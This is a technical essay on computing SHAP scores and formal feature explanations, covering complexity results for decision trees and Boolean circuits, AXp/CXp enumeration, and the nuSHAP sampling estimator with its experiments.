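Decision trees allow a shortcut because of the additivity axiom. Take a tree with yes/no features and outputs 0 and 1 that never tests a feature twice on the same path. Its average output is the sum of the chances of reaching each leaf with output 1, so each of these leaves is a small game of its own. Only the features on the path to the leaf matter in that game. Fixing a feature that agrees with the path doubles the chance of reaching the leaf, and fixing one that disagrees cuts the chance to zero. The agreeing features are interchangeable, as are the disagreeing ones, so a short sum gives their Shapley values. For the three-feature switch at (1, 0, 1), the two leaves give the scores found earlier:

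| Leaf with output 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1/8 | −3/8 | 0 |
| x1 = 0 and x3 = 1 | −3/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Sum | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |

Marcelo Arenas, Pablo Barceló, Leopoldo Bertossi and Mikaël Monet found a fast algorithm for computing SHAP scores for a wider class of models in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020). A Boolean circuit computes its output with AND, OR and NOT gates. It is decomposable if no two inputs of an AND gate depend on the same feature, and deterministic if no two inputs of an OR gate are ever 1 together. The probability that an AND gate outputs 1 is then the product of its inputs' probabilities, and for an OR gate it is their sum, so one pass through the circuit gives the average output. Yes/no decision trees and several kinds of decision diagram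 are special cases of these circuits.

That algorithm assumed a uniform distribution. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas and colleagues, 2021) extended it to independent features whose values are not equally common. Guy Van den Broeck and three co-authors showed more generally that the scores can be obtained by computing average outputs several times.

The reverse also holds. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who has them can work out how many inputs get a 1. Exact SHAP scores are therefore hard to compute wherever this counting is hard, including for formulas made of alternatives, such as "approve if A and B, or if C and D". For such formulas, Arenas and colleagues prove that, under widely held assumptions, no fast algorithm can approximate the scores to within any chosen percentage, or even decide which of two features has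 the smaller score.

### Relevance is harder to decide

To show that a feature is relevant, one needs a set of features that is sufficient with it and insufficient without it. Checking such a set requires confirming the prediction for every matching input, which can itself be hard. Deciding relevance is therefore complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class of problems that would be in NP if the checker could use a perfect solver for NP problems.

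For deterministic decomposable circuits, the check is easy, because one can count how many matching inputs get the prediction and so tell whether all of them do. Finding the right set is still hard, and deciding relevance is NP-complete for these circuits. But *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022), by Huang, Marques-Silva and three co-authors, gives an algorithm for this that scaled well in its experiments.

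Relevant features are easy to find in a decision tree. Each leaf with a different prediction gives one candidate CXp, the set of features on its path whose tests the instance fails. The minimal candidates are the CXps, and a feature is relevant if it occurs in one of them. In the switch at (1, 0, 1), the two leaves with output 1 give {2} and {1}. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) extends the result to more general decision trees.

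Necessary features, which occur in every AXp, are much easier to find. A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction, so trying its other values one by one is enough.

In their first paper, Huang and Marques-Silva used the hardness of deciding relevance to argue against repairing SHAP scores. Suppose that some score is zero exactly for irrelevant features and that a fast algorithm computes it for deterministic decomposable circuits. Checking which scores are zero would then decide relevance, which is NP-complete, so P would equal NP. They concluded that a corrected definition either didn't exist or was unlikely to be fast to compute. The sufficiency game has since provided such a definition, so its scores are unlikely to be fast to compute. The same argument applies to the Banzhaf index and to every count of AXps or CXps.

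### Corrected scores are hard even on decision trees

Relevance is easy to decide for decision trees, so this argument doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for them. A different argument does, based on counting the vertex covers of a graph. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and counting these sets is #P-hard.

The model is a decision tree with one yes/no feature per junction, and the input to explain has every feature equal to 0. The tree finds the first junction whose feature is 1, then tests, one by one, the later junctions that share a street with it. It outputs 1 if it finds another 1 and 0 otherwise. The prediction for the all-0 input is 0, and reaching a leaf with output 1 requires changing exactly two features, the two ends of a street. The CXps are therefore the streets, and the sufficient sets are the postings that guard every street.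 The tree needs at most one test per junction and one per street.

We can add one more feature, z, at the top of the tree and make the output 1 whenever z = 1. Every sufficient set must then contain z, so fixing z settles the prediction exactly when the features already fixed guard every street. With n junctions, the Banzhaf index of z is the number of successful postings divided by 2^n, so a fast algorithm for the index would also give a fast way to count successful postings.

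The corrected SHAP score of z weights postings by their size, so one score is not enough to recover the count. Adding more features that work like z changes the weights. Computing the score of z with 0, 1, ..., n added features gives n + 1 equations, whose solution is the number of postings of each size.

In their April 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues write that nobody has devised a polynomial-time algorithm for corrected SHAP scores, and they call computing these scores exactly an open topic. The town example shows that no such algorithm exists for decision trees in general unless P = NP.

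| Task | Decision trees | Deterministic decomposable circuits | Logical formulas in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP scores | fast | fast | #P-hard |
| Deciding relevance | fast | NP-complete | second level of the hierarchy |
| Counting a feature's CXps | fast | not fast unless P = NP | not fast unless P = NP |
| Counting a feature's AXps, Banzhaf index, corrected SHAP score | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

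Huang and Marques-Silva expected in 2023 that a count of explanations would be efficient for decision trees if it used CXps, and the third row supports this. The CXp count is the only rival score in the table that is fast to compute for any of these models, and it can rank features differently from the same count over AXps.

The corrected SHAP scores can also be computed in practice for some linear classifiers. With yes/no features, a linear classifier is a weighted vote, and its corrected SHAP scores are the voters' Shapley-Shubik power indices. Computing these is #P-complete in general, but Létoffé and colleagues note that some methods have a running time that depends on the size of the weights. These methods count the sets of features with each size and total weight, which is practical when the weights are moderate whole numbers.

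### Listing the explanations

Researchers can find an AXp with an automated reasoner by writing the model as logical constraints, then adding a constraint that the output differs from the prediction and one constraint per feature that fixes it to its value in the instance. Together, these constraints contradict each other. As Marques-Silva explains, a minimal set of feature constraints that still contradicts the model and output constraints is an AXp, and a minimal set whose removal resolves the contradiction is a CXp. Researchers can therefore find both with existing programs for locating contradictions.

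In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva reports that solvers can explain fairly complex tree ensembles, but for neural networks he sees "no observable improvements" in computing ordinary AXps since the first experiments in 2019. Researchers have turned to explanations that hold only within some distance of the instance, or only on a sample of inputs. He also warns that publicly available explainers can contain bugs, in which case the formal guarantee is worthless.

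Even with a perfect solver, there can be too many AXps to list. For the model (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4) AND so on, at the input where every feature is 1, changing the output requires changing both features in some pair, so the CXps are the pairs. Each AXp contains one feature from every pair. With 60 features there are 30 CXps and more than a billion AXps, although by symmetry every feature should get the same score.

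*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, by Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, approximates the share of AXps that contain a feature by listing explanations until time runs out. The procedure uses the duality between AXps and CXps:

1. Find a minimal set Y that shares a feature with every AXp found so far and contains no CXp found so far. If there is none, the lists are complete.
2. Ask the solver whether the prediction can change when the features in Y are free and all others are fixed.
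3. If it can, Y is a CXp, because any smaller set would leave one of the known AXps fixed.
4. If it can't, the features outside Y are sufficient. Remove features from them one at a time until an AXp remains, add it to the list and return to step 1.

For the switch at (1, 1, 1), Y starts empty, and the first AXp might be {1, 2}. The next Y might be {1}, which can't change the output, so the procedure finds the AXp {2, 3}. It then confirms the CXps {2} and {1, 3} and stops. Stopping after the first AXp would have given features 1, 2 and 3 shares of 1, 1 and 0 instead of the correct 1/2, 1 and 1/2. Stopping early can thus miss a relevant feature, although it never credits an irrelevant one. The solver's search order determines which AXps come first, so they are not a random sample, and the estimate comes without a margin of error.

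The procedure searches for CXps and collects AXps as a by-product because this yields many AXps early. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) found that searching for AXps directly starts more slowly but usually finishes much earlier. Its method therefore starts by searching for CXps and switches to AXps when, for example, recent CXps are much smaller on average than recent AXps.

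Scores based on minimal explanations are easier to compute in the database setting that Bienvenu and colleagues study. A typical query there needs only a few facts for an answer, which limits the number of minimal explanations. Summing over them is therefore fast, even where the Shapley value of the game with payoffs 0 and 1 is #P-hard. An AXp, by contrast, can contain any number of features.

### Estimating corrected SHAP scores by sampling

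Since exact corrected scores are out of reach for most models, Marques-Silva and colleagues estimate them with a general method that Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published in 2009. Their prototype, nuSHAP, does the following for each instance:

1. Choose a margin of error ε and an acceptable probability α of exceeding it, and calculate how many random orders of the features this requires.
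2. Draw a random order and fix the features one after another.
3. After each step, test whether the fixed features form a sufficient set. The feature that first makes them sufficient gets one point.
4. After all the orders, divide each feature's points by the number of orders.

In the paper's example, a tree with four features has the single AXp {1, 2}, and the random order is 3, 1, 4, 2. The set of features added so far becomes sufficient only when feature 2 is added, so feature 2 gets the point.

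The experiments used ε = 0.0015 and α = 0.015. By the usual normal approximation, such a narrow margin can require sampling about 660,000 feature orderings. There is no need to test every step in each ordering, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. A binary search could find the feature that makes the set sufficient, among 784, with about ten tests per ordering.

An irrelevant feature never gets a point, so its estimate is exactly zero, but a relevant feature's estimate can also be zero. Suppose there are 40 features and fixing any 20 of the first 39 settles the prediction, except that one particular group of 20 also needs the fortieth. The fortieth feature is relevant, but it settles the prediction in only about one in 2.8 trillion orders, so sampling would almost certainly miss it. Because sampling doesn't decide relevance, it can be fast without contradicting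 the hardness results.

The test in step 3 takes a lot of computation for a complex model, so nuSHAP replaces the model with a table of inputs and their predictions. A set counts as sufficient if every row with a different prediction also differs from the instance in at least one of the set's features. In the paper's example, 12 of the table's 16 rows have a different prediction. Fixing feature 1 rules out eight of these rows, feature 3 rules out two more, and feature 4 rules out another. One row remains, so {1, 3, 4} is not sufficient. The time for one test is at most proportional to the number of rows times the number of features.

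### Experiments with nuSHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP tool on eleven datasets, using a laptop. They explained 50 randomly chosen instances of each dataset, or 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave nuSHAP the same inputs that the SHAP tool had sampled.

They compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap. It takes the proportion of features that the two rankings share in their top one, top two and so on up to the top five, and gives the top places the most weight. The table compares nuSHAP with the ranking by absolute SHAP scores.

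| Dataset (features) | Model | Average rows | Mean overlap | SHAP tool, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (14) | logistic regression | 68,046 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral (6) | logistic regression | 64 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris (4) | decision tree | 955 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 (6) | decision tree | 64 | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 (42) | nearest neighbours | 9,203 | 0.19 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
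| spambase (57) | nearest neighbours | 13,654 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf (44) | nearest neighbours | 36,460 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 (166) | boosted trees | 3,930 | 0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 (85) | boosted trees | 2,961 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna (180) | boosted trees | 2,757 | 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST (784) | neural network | 2,930 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

They conclude that the two tools' scores have "essentially no correlation", and they find it surprising that the overlap is never 1. But the measure can't reach 1 with these settings, because the weights for the top five places are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Two identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 for iris, which has four features. The highest values they report are 0.97 for corral and mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so some rankings did match.

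Two random rankings of six features would overlap by about 0.30 on average, and two random rankings of 166 features by about 0.01. The real overlaps are higher than chance on every dataset except MNIST, so the rankings are related but often very different.

The two tools estimate different scores, so a low overlap doesn't show that the SHAP tool estimates its own scores badly. For corral and mux6, the SHAP tool used a setting that goes through every set of features, and the rows covered almost all 64 possible inputs, so the disagreement there must come largely from the definitions. Ties could also lower the overlap. If only two features have non-zero corrected scores, the other three places in the top five are filled arbitrarily.

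The run times show that the method is practical, and nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven datasets. But it started from inputs that the SHAP tool had already sampled, so its times probably don't include querying the model.

For large models, the bigger concern is the sample, because a set of features counts as sufficient once no sampled row with a different prediction matches the instance on those features. If each fixed pixel ruled out half of the remaining rows, twelve pixels would be enough for MNIST, however the network classifies other images. The margin of error accounts for the random orders but not for differences between the model's behavior on the sample and its behavior on all inputs.

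The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues repeats these results without adding larger models or new run times. For models that a reasoner can handle, it suggests testing sufficiency on the model itself, which would remove the gap.

### How accurate the SHAP tool is

The SHAP tool also does not compute the scores exactly, since it ranked the features entirely correctly in 3.53 per cent of the 3,200 test instances. Those instances are all the possible inputs of the six trees, not a sample of real cases. All 113 correct rankings come from two of the trees, mux6 (50 of 64 instances) and 3of9 (63 of 512). In the worst case, a single instance of xd6, the tool misordered more than 24 of the 36 pairs of features.

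Requiring a fully correct ranking is a strict test, and ties can make it stricter. Several of the benchmark functions treat groups of features alike, which can give those features equal exact scores. Estimates will tend to break these ties, and if a broken tie counts as an error, the error rate overstates how much the estimates would mislead a reader.

SHAP scores need not have these errors. For the small trees in the test, exact scores are fast to compute. For larger models, the random-order method also works with the SHAP game if one can compute or estimate the average outputs. It would give SHAP scores their own margin of error, though it could still put two features with nearly equal scores in the wrong order.

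Only one experiment supports the figure. The same researchers' later nuSHAP experiments don't confirm it, because they compare the tool with corrected SHAP scores instead of exact ones.
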